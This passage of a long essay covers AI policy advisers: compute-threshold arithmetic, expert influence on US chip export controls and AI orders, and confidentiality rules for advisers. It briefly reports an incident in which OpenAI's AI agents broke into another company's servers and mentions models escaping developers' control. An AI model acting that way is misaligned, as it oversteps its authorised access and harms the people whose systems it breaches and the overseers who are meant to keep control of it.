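| 400 billion parameters in total, but only 40 billion in use for each token | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No |

The last row describes a common design called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the model. An adviser who didn't ask about it would overestimate the total by a factor of ten.

The rule of thumb is also approximate, since it leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares the tokens in a passage with one another. In a model with 126 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide, trained on passages of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 4.2 per cent. That alone would bring the total to just over 10²⁶.

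The specialist could check her estimate against the hardware. If the company runs 30,000 H100s for 90 days and gets 40 per cent of their peak speed, it performs about 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 45 per cent, it performs about 1.04 × 10²⁶. This method doesn't settle the question either, unless the company has measured how efficiently its chips ran.

An honest adviser would therefore tell the aide that the model is too close to the threshold to call. She would explain that the company needs to disclose how many parameters each token uses, how many tokens the model processes, including repeats, and how much compute goes into later training. She would also ask which law the aide has in mind, because California's counts fine-tuning and other later changes towards the total, while Biden's order did not specify whether they count. She can be confident that the model exceeds the EU's threshold if every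 token uses all 400 billion parameters, because the estimate is then more than nine times the limit.

She might add that a company this close to the threshold can stay below it by training on slightly less text, which would make the model hardly any safer. The memo should say that whether 10²⁶ is a sensible threshold is a judgement.

The same arithmetic applies to the 2026 rule on rented chips. A foreign data centre may provide about 760 H100s without triggering the new requirement. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

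### Whether the experts caused the policies

Matheny, who left the White House in 2022 and became president of RAND, made the boldest claim of influence. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that the White House would announce the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

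"Informed" could mean anything from a footnote to a first draft. Matheny probably meant the tighter chip controls the government issued that month, not the original ones from 2022. Heim joined RAND the following January, so anything RAND contributed to those controls or to the executive order came before he arrived.

Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a stronger claim in a letter to Matheny. He wrote that RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting the executive order, particularly the section on AI safety. He cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. He also pointed out that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made in testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

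The official testified on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed the order, and White House staff were probably well into the drafting by then. RAND may have persuaded them, or its official may have recommended ideas that were already in the drafts, and comparing the testimony with the order can't show which.

Cruz objected to RAND's connections as well as its access. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16m in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI, and Matheny was one of five members of a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Cruz argued that the order protected established AI companies, including those with ties to RAND. His letter is a political attack that relies heavily on press reports, and in it he also accuses RAND of helping the government to censor social media. But the grant and Matheny's seat on the trust would matter to any official deciding how far to rely on RAND's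 advice.

RAND gave a more modest account. According to the letter, a spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. *Election 2024 Countdown*, which appears to reprint a Fox News Digital story, quotes a spokesperson as saying Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. That could be true even if his staff wrote several paragraphs. RAND probably supplied text, but the evidence doesn't make it likely that the White House would have chosen a different policy without it.

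Matheny's influence is also hard to separate from his earlier jobs. According to ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, he had been an assistant director of national intelligence and a member of the National Security Commission on AI before he went to the White House. Officials who took RAND's calls in 2023 may have been his former colleagues.

Competition with China is an alternative explanation for the chip controls. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that the government cited national security when it introduced them in 2022. A government determined to slow a rival might have restricted chips even if no one had heard of compute governance, though it would still have needed someone to specify which chips to restrict.

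Later events are a better test, because policy changed sharply while the specialists' advice stayed much the same. In 2025 Nvidia gave the US government a report warning that Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, would gain if Nvidia could not sell in China. Nvidia estimated that Huawei would sell a million AI chips that year, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026).

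McGuire measured the threat by processing power instead. He calculated that 800,000 units of one of Huawei's best chips would provide only 5.3 per cent of the processing power of Nvidia's output for the year. An official who counted chips would see Huawei as a much more serious rival than one who compared processing power. She could not treat either Nvidia or McGuire as neutral, because Nvidia had sales at stake and McGuire had worked in the administration that wrote the controls, but she could ask both to use the same measure.

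Nvidia got much of what it wanted. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump agreed to let it sell the H200, which is more powerful than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The following month the Commerce Department stopped refusing licences for such chips by default and began to review each application, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains.

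Policy shifted again in November 2026, after a scandal in which Huang briefly lost his job. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the affair had "obviously had a major impact" on the government's willingness to restrict rented computing power. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, thought officials must have started work on the 132-page rule long before the scandal, given its length. Both could be right, since the scandal may have opened a policy window for a rule that somebody had already drafted.

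Experts therefore seem to have had little control over whether the government restricted chips, but more chance to influence how it did so. The 2026 rule counts "linked data centers" together so that a company can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips between connected sites, a loophole that someone had to foresee. The rule also requires exporters to find out how foreign data centres vet their customers. This resembles the scheme that Heim helped to propose in 2023, but the requirement could have come from several other sources. Members of Congress had also been considering limits on remote access, and the Commerce Department's press release credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

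### When the policy changes

The diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted the world into three groups of countries with different access to American chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Heim and three other experts explained how it would work. By May the new administration had announced that it would not enforce the rule, so detailed knowledge of the three groups was no longer needed. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the diffusion rule.

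Knowledge of the underlying problem stayed useful for longer. On the same programme, the chip analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that Malaysia was rapidly adding data centres, many of them for Chinese companies. Malaysia is one of the countries the 2026 rule singles out, so an expert who had followed its data centres was still useful 22 months later.

Reversals can even create work, since each new rule needs explaining. They also leave officials unsure what is happening in practice. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped. An aide who read only the licensing rule, or only the number of approvals, would have misjudged how many chips China was getting.

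A greater danger for the specialist is that compute becomes a poor guide to what AI can do. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the technology has already outgrown a policy centred on hardware. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that nearly matched a leading American model using less advanced chips.

Two experts quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* drew a narrower conclusion, that chip controls can still slow a country that is trying to lead in AI but won't stop it from following. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security said that reaching a given level of ability takes less compute over time, while advancing the frontier takes more. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project said that developers at the frontier need both efficient algorithms and raw compute, and can't substitute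 one for the other.

Chinese developers seem to agree that chips still matter. After the November 2026 rule, the Shanghai investor Bob Chen described their mood as "worried" and called the combined American measures a "total lockdown" in the short term.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date faster than export controls do. Suppose developers halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would then take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, far below a threshold of 10²⁶. Companies with more money would also train larger models, so the rule would cover more models every year while still missing some that would have worried the people who wrote it. Legislators who wrote 10²⁶ into law will need advice on when to change it, and Heim, who has called training compute a crude proxy for risk, is an obvious person to ask. A specialist whose reputation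 depended on the number would find it harder to recommend a change.

Heim's case has the same limit as CSET's, since people write about it only because governments turned out to want the work. But the field's history includes a rare example of work that came too early. Fedasiuk recalled that the Commerce Department considered controlling access to computing power as early as the mid-2000s, but its lawyers concluded that it had no authority to do so. The 2026 rule claims that authority. Fedasiuk did not name the people behind the earlier proposal, who were working on the right question about 20 years too soon.

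## Confidentiality: customs, laws and breaches

The public record rarely shows which officials call an adviser or what they ask, as in Lennart Heim's case. The anonymous policy worker who recommended discretion in 2023 did not explain what an adviser should be discreet about. What an office tells an expert ranges from information she could repeat harmlessly to information she could be imprisoned for repeating.

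### What an adviser may have to keep private

Sometimes the secret is only that a conversation took place. A Republican aide who phones an expert known for supporting AI regulation may not want her party's leaders to know she called, even if she only asked how chips work. If the expert then lists the office as a client on her website, she gains a little prestige but harms the aide.

Outsiders can usually learn more from the question an office asked an expert than from the fact that it called. In the earlier example of the audit bill, an aide asked an engineer what an audit would cost a company with 50 employees. Anyone who follows AI legislation could guess that the office was considering an exemption for small companies. A lobbyist for a company with 60 employees, just above the possible cutoff, would then know which office to visit.

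Draft documents show what an office is still considering, including ideas it will drop. In November 2025 somebody leaked a draft of President Trump's executive order challenging state AI laws. The leak gave his opponents about three weeks to organise against the order before he signed a version of it in December.

Companies and governments also have secrets. An engineer who tests an unreleased AI model may find a way around its safeguards that a criminal could use. An adviser at an intelligence briefing may learn who is smuggling chips. Contracts and criminal law protect much of this information, but little except custom keeps an aide's question confidential.

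The engineer can still use what she knows. She can publish an article on the cost of audits the following month, as long as nobody can tell from it who asked her or why.

### Rules for meetings

The best-known rule for private meetings comes from Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, and dates from 1927. Under the Chatham House Rule, people may use what they hear at a meeting, but may not reveal who said it, who the speaker works for or who else attended. Journalists and officials also use some older terms, which people often confuse. Chatham House's *Code of conduct* defines two of them, "on the record" and "off the record". "On background" comes from journalism, and its exact conditions depend on what the reporter and the source agree.

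| Terms | May a listener repeat the information? | May she identify the speaker? |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Yes | Yes, by name |
| Chatham House Rule | Yes | No, and she may not identify anyone else who attended |
| On background | Yes, on the terms agreed | Usually only by a description, such as "a Senate aide" |
| Off the record | Not for publication | No |

The Chatham House Rule lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. If an aide mentions at such a meeting that "one office" is drafting an exemption for small companies, every lobbyist in the room may act on it. If she wants to keep the plan quiet, she needs a stricter promise. Even "off the record" may not be strict enough, because a ban on publication leaves it unclear whether a listener may tell a colleague. An expert who is unsure of the terms should ask before the aide starts talking.

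The Rule also works badly in small groups. If only one of five people at a meeting designs chips, repeating a remark about chip design practically identifies the speaker to anyone who knows the guest list.

Chatham House tells organisers to read the Rule out or send it round beforehand, and to keep a written record of any agreement to use it. It can expel members who break the Rule at its own events and refuse to invite back guests who do, but it takes no responsibility for breaches elsewhere. A Washington think tank that borrows the Rule can do little to an offender except stop inviting her.

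The most important custom for an adviser with several clients is not to carry one office's plans to another, and no code covers it. Suppose the engineer is helping two senators with rival AI bills. An aide to the first tells her that his boss would give up mandatory audits for better whistleblower protection. The second senator's aide then asks her what the first senator really wants. She can explain the first senator's published bill, but she can't mention the possible trade. If she thinks the two offices should talk, she can ask the first aide for permission to suggest it.

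Keeping confidences can be frustrating, because the engineer may watch two offices argue for weeks over something she knows they could settle. Lobbyists are often less strict, and the help that Hall and Deardorff describe them giving legislators includes news about wavering colleagues. Legislators value such news, but an aide who receives it also learns that the lobbyist may share her own plans with others.

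### Why people keep confidences without a contract

Experts don't sign a confidentiality agreement before most of these conversations, so if one gossips, the office can't sue her and can only stop calling her. Whether that deters her depends on what she would gain from a leak and how much future work she would lose.

Suppose each future consultation is worth v to the adviser, in income, influence or satisfaction. She values a consultation one period from now at a fraction d of what it would be worth today. If she keeps the confidence, she can expect consultations worth vd, vd², vd³ and so on, which add up to v × d/(1 − d). If she leaks, she gains g immediately, perhaps as a favour from a journalist, but there is a probability p that the office finds out and never calls again. The leak fails to pay when

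g < p × v × d/(1 − d).

With p = 0.5, v = 1 and d = 0.9, the limit is 0.5 × 1 × 9 = 4.5, so the leak would have to be worth more to her than four and a half consultations.

The fraction d reflects the chance that the relationship will last as well as the adviser's patience. The limit changes a good deal with her circumstances:

| Situation | p | v | d | Largest gain that fails to tempt her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
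| Starting case | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Dozens of people saw the draft, so the office would rarely identify her | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The aide will probably leave soon | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three offices would stop calling | 0.5 | 3 | 0.9 | 13.5 |

The last row may explain why the custom holds so well in small circles. Offices find experts through friends of friends, who can pass on warnings as well as recommendations. The third row suggests that confidences are least safe when a majority changes, as it will in the House in January 2027. A departing Republican aide has no more committee work to offer, but she may turn up in another office or at a think tank, and she will remember which experts broke her confidence.

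An office can weaken its deterrent by blaming the wrong people. If it responds to a leak by also dropping each innocent adviser with a probability of 0.2, an adviser gains less by keeping quiet, because she may lose the work anyway. In the starting case, the limit falls from 4.5 to (0.5 − 0.2) × 9 = 2.7. If the office dropped everyone who had seen the document, none of them would have a selfish reason to keep quiet.

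These numbers are invented, and the temptation they illustrate doesn't apply to the many people who keep confidences because they think it is right. The calculation is also hard to check against real cases, because there seems to be no well-documented example of an outside AI adviser who lost access for betraying an office. Such cases could still be common, since an office that stops calling an adviser has no reason to announce it. The best evidence is still Haynes and colleagues' interviews with Australian health officials, who gave leaks as one reason for avoiding unfamiliar researchers.

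The nearest AI example involved a political staff member. In January 2024 a journalist published the final text of the EU's AI Act, which negotiators had settled the month before but not released. An adviser in the European Parliament then posted a more readable version online under her own name. Because the negotiations were over and the text was already public, her post can't have disrupted many people's plans. Leaking the same text during the negotiations would have been far more damaging.

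### Advice to Congress and to American agencies

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies. The statute, as published on the government's govinfo site, excludes Congress from the definition of "agency", so a journalist can't use FOIA to get the engineer's memo from a senator's files.

The engineer shouldn't rely on this too heavily. The senator's office can publish the memo whenever it likes. If the engineer works at a public university, her state's public-records law may give a journalist access to her copy. States also differ on whether legislators' correspondence is open to the public, which matters because most AI bills are now in state legislatures.

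An email to a federal agency becomes a record that anyone can request. Exemption 5 may still allow the agency to withhold it. The exemption covers memos and letters within or between agencies that the government would not have to hand over in a lawsuit, which in practice mostly means lawyers' work and internal deliberation. The protection for deliberation ends after 25 years, according to the Department of Justice's training slides, *Exemption 5*.

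The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Deliberative Process Privilege* lists the usual reasons for this protection, which are to let officials discuss policy frankly and to keep people from mistaking a proposal for a decision. But an exemption permits an agency to withhold a record without requiring it to. The Department of Justice's *Policy Guidance* made this point in 1979, and since 2016 an agency that withholds a record has also had to show that it can foresee harm from releasing it. An official who promises to keep an expert's memo private therefore can't be sure that a successor will keep the promise.

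According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, several courts have treated an outsider's advice as internal when an agency asked for it and the outsider was in effect doing an employee's job. The expert doesn't need a contract. One appeals court protected from disclosure the opinions of volunteers whom the military had consulted about its rules for trying terrorism suspects.

The Supreme Court set a limit in 2001, when it ruled unanimously that letters several Native American tribes had sent to the Interior Department were not internal. The tribes were seeking a government benefit at the expense of other applicants, and the Court reasoned that they had their own interests in mind, however legitimate. Lower courts have had trouble applying this ruling. One protected the communications of a contractor that sold security scanners to the government and hoped to sell more, because its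 interests were not opposed to the government's. Another held that a paid consultant's "deep-seated views" did not disqualify him, and remarked that it would be unusual for agencies to consult only experts who had never published an opinion.

In 2019 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states refused to treat any outsider's advice as internal, because the text of the law doesn't mention outsiders. A larger panel of the same court reversed that position in 2021.

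If the Commerce Department asked an independent academic whether 10²⁶ operations is a sensible threshold for an AI rule, it could probably withhold her reply. The argument for secrecy would be much weaker if she sent the same letter without being asked. It would also be weak for the report in which Nvidia warned the government about Huawei, because Nvidia wanted permission to sell its chips. A separate exemption for confidential business information might cover parts of that report.

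Under FOIA, an agency can protect advice it receives from Congress from disclosure, but not advice it gives to Congress, according to Department of Justice training material. A government scientist who helps a committee with a bill should therefore write her emails assuming that strangers will read them.

### Committees that have to meet in public

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the executive branch sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to get collective advice. Such a group normally has to announce its meetings, let the public in and make its records available, but it can close a meeting for specific reasons, such as discussing classified information. The act doesn't cover an official who asks several people for their individual views, so an official can get five experts' opinions in private by phoning them one at a time.

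A lawsuit against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence tested these rules. Congress created the commission in 2018, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, sued the commission and complained that the public could not attend any of its plenary or working-group meetings in its first year.

According to Lawfare, EPIC won a ruling in December 2019 that the commission had to answer FOIA requests, and another in June 2020 that it also had to hold open meetings and publish its materials. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020) describes FOIA as backward looking, because it gives people existing documents on request, and the committee act as forward looking, because a committee has to give notice before it meets. The judge decided that one body could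 be subject to both laws.

A commission that advises the president on AI can have much less privacy than one of its members giving advice by phone. This may be sensible, since a commission carries more weight, but it gives officials a reason to call members individually instead.

### Security clearances

An American expert needs a government agency, or an employer that does classified work, to sponsor her for a security clearance. She fills in a long questionnaire about her finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and investigators check her answers. If officials approve her, she signs an agreement not to disclose classified information, which still binds her after she leaves the job. Even with a clearance, she may see only what she needs for her work. Members of Congress don't need clearances, but their aides do.

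A security clearance lets an adviser join discussions that other experts can't, such as those on chip smuggling, but it also restricts what she can say outside them. If a newspaper misreports the number of smuggled chips, she may not be allowed to correct it, even in private with an aide who has no clearance. An expert without a clearance can speculate freely from public sources.

### British committees and the EU's scientific panel

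Unlike its American counterpart, Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers the legislature. Anyone can request records from the House of Commons or the House of Lords, but the act does not cover individual members of parliament. Government departments can withhold material about policy they are still forming, and advice whose release would discourage frank discussion. In most such cases they must weigh the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in release, so an applicant can argue that the public interest favours release. American requesters lack this argument for documents covered by Exemption 5, because courts there do not consider how much a requester needs them.

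Another British exemption covers information that someone gave the government in confidence. It would probably protect much of what AI companies tell the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department.

Britain also has a code of practice for its scientific advisory committees. Under the code, they should publish their agendas, minutes and final advice, and keep a public register of members' interests, though no such register covers a minister's private adviser.

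The EU has written the most detailed rules for AI experts. Its AI Act created a scientific panel to help enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the European Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). *Article 68*, on the same site, requires members to keep the information they obtain confidential and bars them from taking instructions from anyone.

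The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires each expert on the panel to declare any interest that could compromise her independence, or that people could reasonably think does so, including relevant circumstances of close family members. She must update the declaration when her circumstances change. She also signs a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss her if she breaks it. The Commission publishes the experts' names, CVs and declarations on its website, along with the panel's opinions, except where these would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

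The panel can ask the Commission to demand information from an AI company if a third of the panel's members support the request. Only the experts working on that task may see what the company sends. They must first state in writing that they will use it only for that task and explain how they will keep it safe. The Commission's AI Office can refuse if it foresees a risk to the data.

The final rules on conflicts of interest are looser than an earlier draft, which barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in an AI provider, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*. The final version bars experts from having jobs or contracts with a provider that could affect their independence. An expert who owns shares in an AI company would have to declare them, but the ban on jobs and contracts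 would not automatically exclude her. The AI Office would have to judge whether she was independent enough, and the public could at least see the interests she had declared.

Under these arrangements, anyone can find out who the advisers are and who employs them, but not what any of them said about a particular company. The European Commission lists all 60 panel members and records that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

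### Agreements with AI developers

Testers usually need the developer's permission to examine a model before its release, and the developer can attach conditions. In August 2024 the US government's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Britain's institute has also relied mostly on voluntary access.

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If a tester finds a question that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, she should tell the developer and not the newspapers. But a developer might also want to hide a result that is merely embarrassing, and a tester who depends on voluntary access has to worry about whether the company will invite her back. Wanting to keep that access discourages her from leaking trade secrets, but it can also make her cautious about publishing criticism.

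METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, partly addressed this problem in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 by disclosing that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. Readers still couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed anything, but they knew it could have. When an expert tells a policymaker about a test result, the policymaker can ask who had to approve sharing it.

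### An adviser who disagreed in public

An adviser can be discreet and still lose a post for speaking publicly, as David Nutt did. He was a psychopharmacologist who chaired the British government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. The council had advised against moving cannabis into a more serious legal category, but the government moved it anyway. In October 2009 a research centre at King's College London published a lecture in which Nutt criticised that decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy.

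Home Secretary Alan Johnson asked Nutt to resign. Nutt had not leaked anything, since the council's advice and most of his evidence were public. Johnson objected that a person could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. The Australian health officials took much the same view of experts who criticised a policy after the government had settled it.

Johnson had a point, because a minister may find it hard to speak frankly to someone who will criticise her on the radio the next morning. But five other members of the council resigned within two weeks of the dismissal, and the dispute made scientists wonder whether it was safe to serve on any official committee. In March 2010 the government published principles under which its independent scientific advisers may speak about their work in public, even when they seem to contradict policy. They still have to respect confidences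 and make clear in what capacity they are speaking.

The principles protect members of official committees. An informal adviser has no post that a minister could dismiss her from, so nobody would notice if an office stopped consulting her for the same reason.

### Three ways to close a meeting

In early 2020 the British government would not name the scientists on its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which was advising it on Covid-19. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, said secrecy protected them from lobbying and followed advice about their safety. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the group included enough people with experience of running a public health response, and they didn't know who else attended its meetings. In April the Guardian reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief political aide, had attended some of them, which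 led people to ask whether the scientists had been free to disagree with him.

On 4 May David King, a former chief scientific adviser, convened a rival group and streamed its discussion online. The government published its own list of participants the same day, leaving out those who refused to be named, and released minutes later that month. The fears for members' safety were reasonable, and some scientists received abuse during the pandemic. But the government could have published the minutes from the start without naming anyone.

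The US Senate did nearly the reverse in 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December. The public knew that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first, along with union and civil rights leaders, and could read many participants' written statements. But the discussions were closed to the press and the public. Senators could listen but not question the speakers from the floor. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, both objected that technology executives were briefing senators in private.

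Schumer defended the closed forums by saying that people speak more candidly in private, which may be right. The four senators published a policy roadmap in May 2024 that drew on the forums, but without a transcript, outsiders could not tell which arguments had persuaded the senators or whether anyone in the room had answered the executives.

The third example is a briefing that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, gave at the Capitol on 16 September 2026. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported a week beforehand that Senator Bernie Sanders was organising it. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) named the other experts as Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. In that incident, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers.

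Because the session was a briefing, not a hearing, nobody took minutes or gave sworn testimony, as HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) explains. The public knows only what participants told reporters afterwards, and the published accounts differ on a small point. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) has Hinton telling lawmakers in the briefing that they had "maybe a year" to act. HuffPost Greece and SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) have him saying it to reporters afterwards. A transcript would settle this and, more importantly, show what evidence he gave for the figure.

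According to SBS News, Sanders invited members of both parties to the private meeting, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came. If privacy made it easier for legislators to attend a meeting their party disliked, it didn't help much. Kennedy then told reporters that even a 1 per cent chance of AI endangering humanity deserved serious attention. Neither he nor Hinton seems to have wanted to keep his own views secret, so a public hearing might have served them just as well.

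### The case for openness

A legislator who acts on private advice may be acting on an error that another expert could have corrected. The public also can't tell whether the adviser had a financial interest, or whether the same few people advise every office. These objections are stronger when the advice becomes binding rules.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed against four agencies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, seeks the federal government's framework for reviewing advanced AI models. Protect Democracy is a nonprofit that litigates over the use of government power. A presidential order in June had called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' exclusive access to their most advanced models. In August an unnamed White House official confirmed that the framework was finished and unclassified, but would not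 tell reporters what was in it.

The complaint alleges that selected AI companies have seen the framework while Congress and the public have not. It argues that legislators can't oversee a programme whose terms they don't know, and that a company excluded from early access to a model can't find out why. It contrasts the government with OpenAI, which published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face incident within about six weeks. These are one side's claims, not a court's findings, but the official's own words, as quoted in the complaint, support the central claim.

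Defenders of confidentiality usually reply that experts and officials won't speak frankly if strangers may read what they said. An expert who knows her email may appear in a newspaper might leave out her doubts, or phone so that there is no record. Some secrecy also has a direct safety purpose. If a government published its exact tests for dangerous abilities, a developer could train a model to pass them. Protect Democracy concedes much of this. It asks only for the framework's text, a list of participants, and the criteria for getting access, not for the classified tests or thresholds.

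That seems a reasonable place to draw the line. The argument about candour applies to advice officials received while writing the framework, which Exemption 5 is meant to protect. It is much weaker for the finished rules, particularly if the companies subject to them already have a copy.

The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee provides some unusually good evidence on whether openness makes advice less candid. In 1993 its members learned that transcripts of their meetings had survived, and the committee later agreed to publish transcripts after a delay of about five years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to compare what members said before and after, paying particular attention to newer members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations.

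The newer members came better prepared but were also more likely to conform, so both sides of the argument were partly right. A measure of how far colleagues took up each member's topics suggested that the benefit of preparation outweighed the harm of conformity. Central bankers meet on a fixed schedule and can't avoid the transcript, while an aide who fears disclosure can call someone from her own phone. The study is therefore better evidence for publishing the deliberations of formal AI panels after a delay than for publishing every aide's correspondence.

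Disclosure does much less harm if it is delayed. The aide's question about companies with 50 employees, for example, is sensitive only until the exemption appears in a published bill. The expert's interests should be disclosed sooner, because a policymaker or a voter needs to know about them while the advice can still influence a decision.

### When to break a confidence

An adviser who learns that an office plans to support a bad bill has no good reason to tell a journalist. Legislators are allowed to be wrong, and she can raise her objections with the office or publish an article on the subject without mentioning what she heard. The same applies if she learns that an agency plans to drop a safety test because companies found it too expensive.

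Suppose instead that she learns an official has told a company to hide a failed safety test from a regulator. If the law requires the company to report the failure, the official is using her silence to conceal an offence, and people could be hurt. The case for speaking is strong, provided she has evidence and not just a suspicion. She should normally go first to someone with the power to investigate, such as an inspector general or the regulator, and reveal no more than they need. Going to the press is easier to justify if those people ignore her or are involved themselves, or if the danger is so immediate that she can't wait for them to act. For classified information, American law offers routes through inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, and an adviser who goes to a newspaper instead risks prosecution.

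The prospect of losing future consultations doesn't deter a person like this, because she hopes to make other people safer, and that can outweigh any number of consultations. But someone who is merely sure of her own opinions may reason the same way. An expert who believes that AI may kill everyone, for example, could justify leaking almost anything.

Official channels reduce the need for that choice. The EU's scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model if a simple majority of its members agree. The Commission has also opened a whistleblower tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026).

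Legal protection for whistleblowers mostly concerns jobs. British law protects workers, American federal law protects government employees, and California's law on advanced AI protects certain employees of the companies that build it. The EU's whistleblowing directive also covers self-employed people and volunteers. But an informal adviser who speaks out is usually punished by no longer being consulted, and no court can order an aide to consult her. Hinton avoided a similar problem by leaving Google in 2023, before he began warning the public about the dangers of AI, so that he could speak freely. An adviser who thinks she may have to speak out can likewise tell an office at the start which secrets she won't keep.
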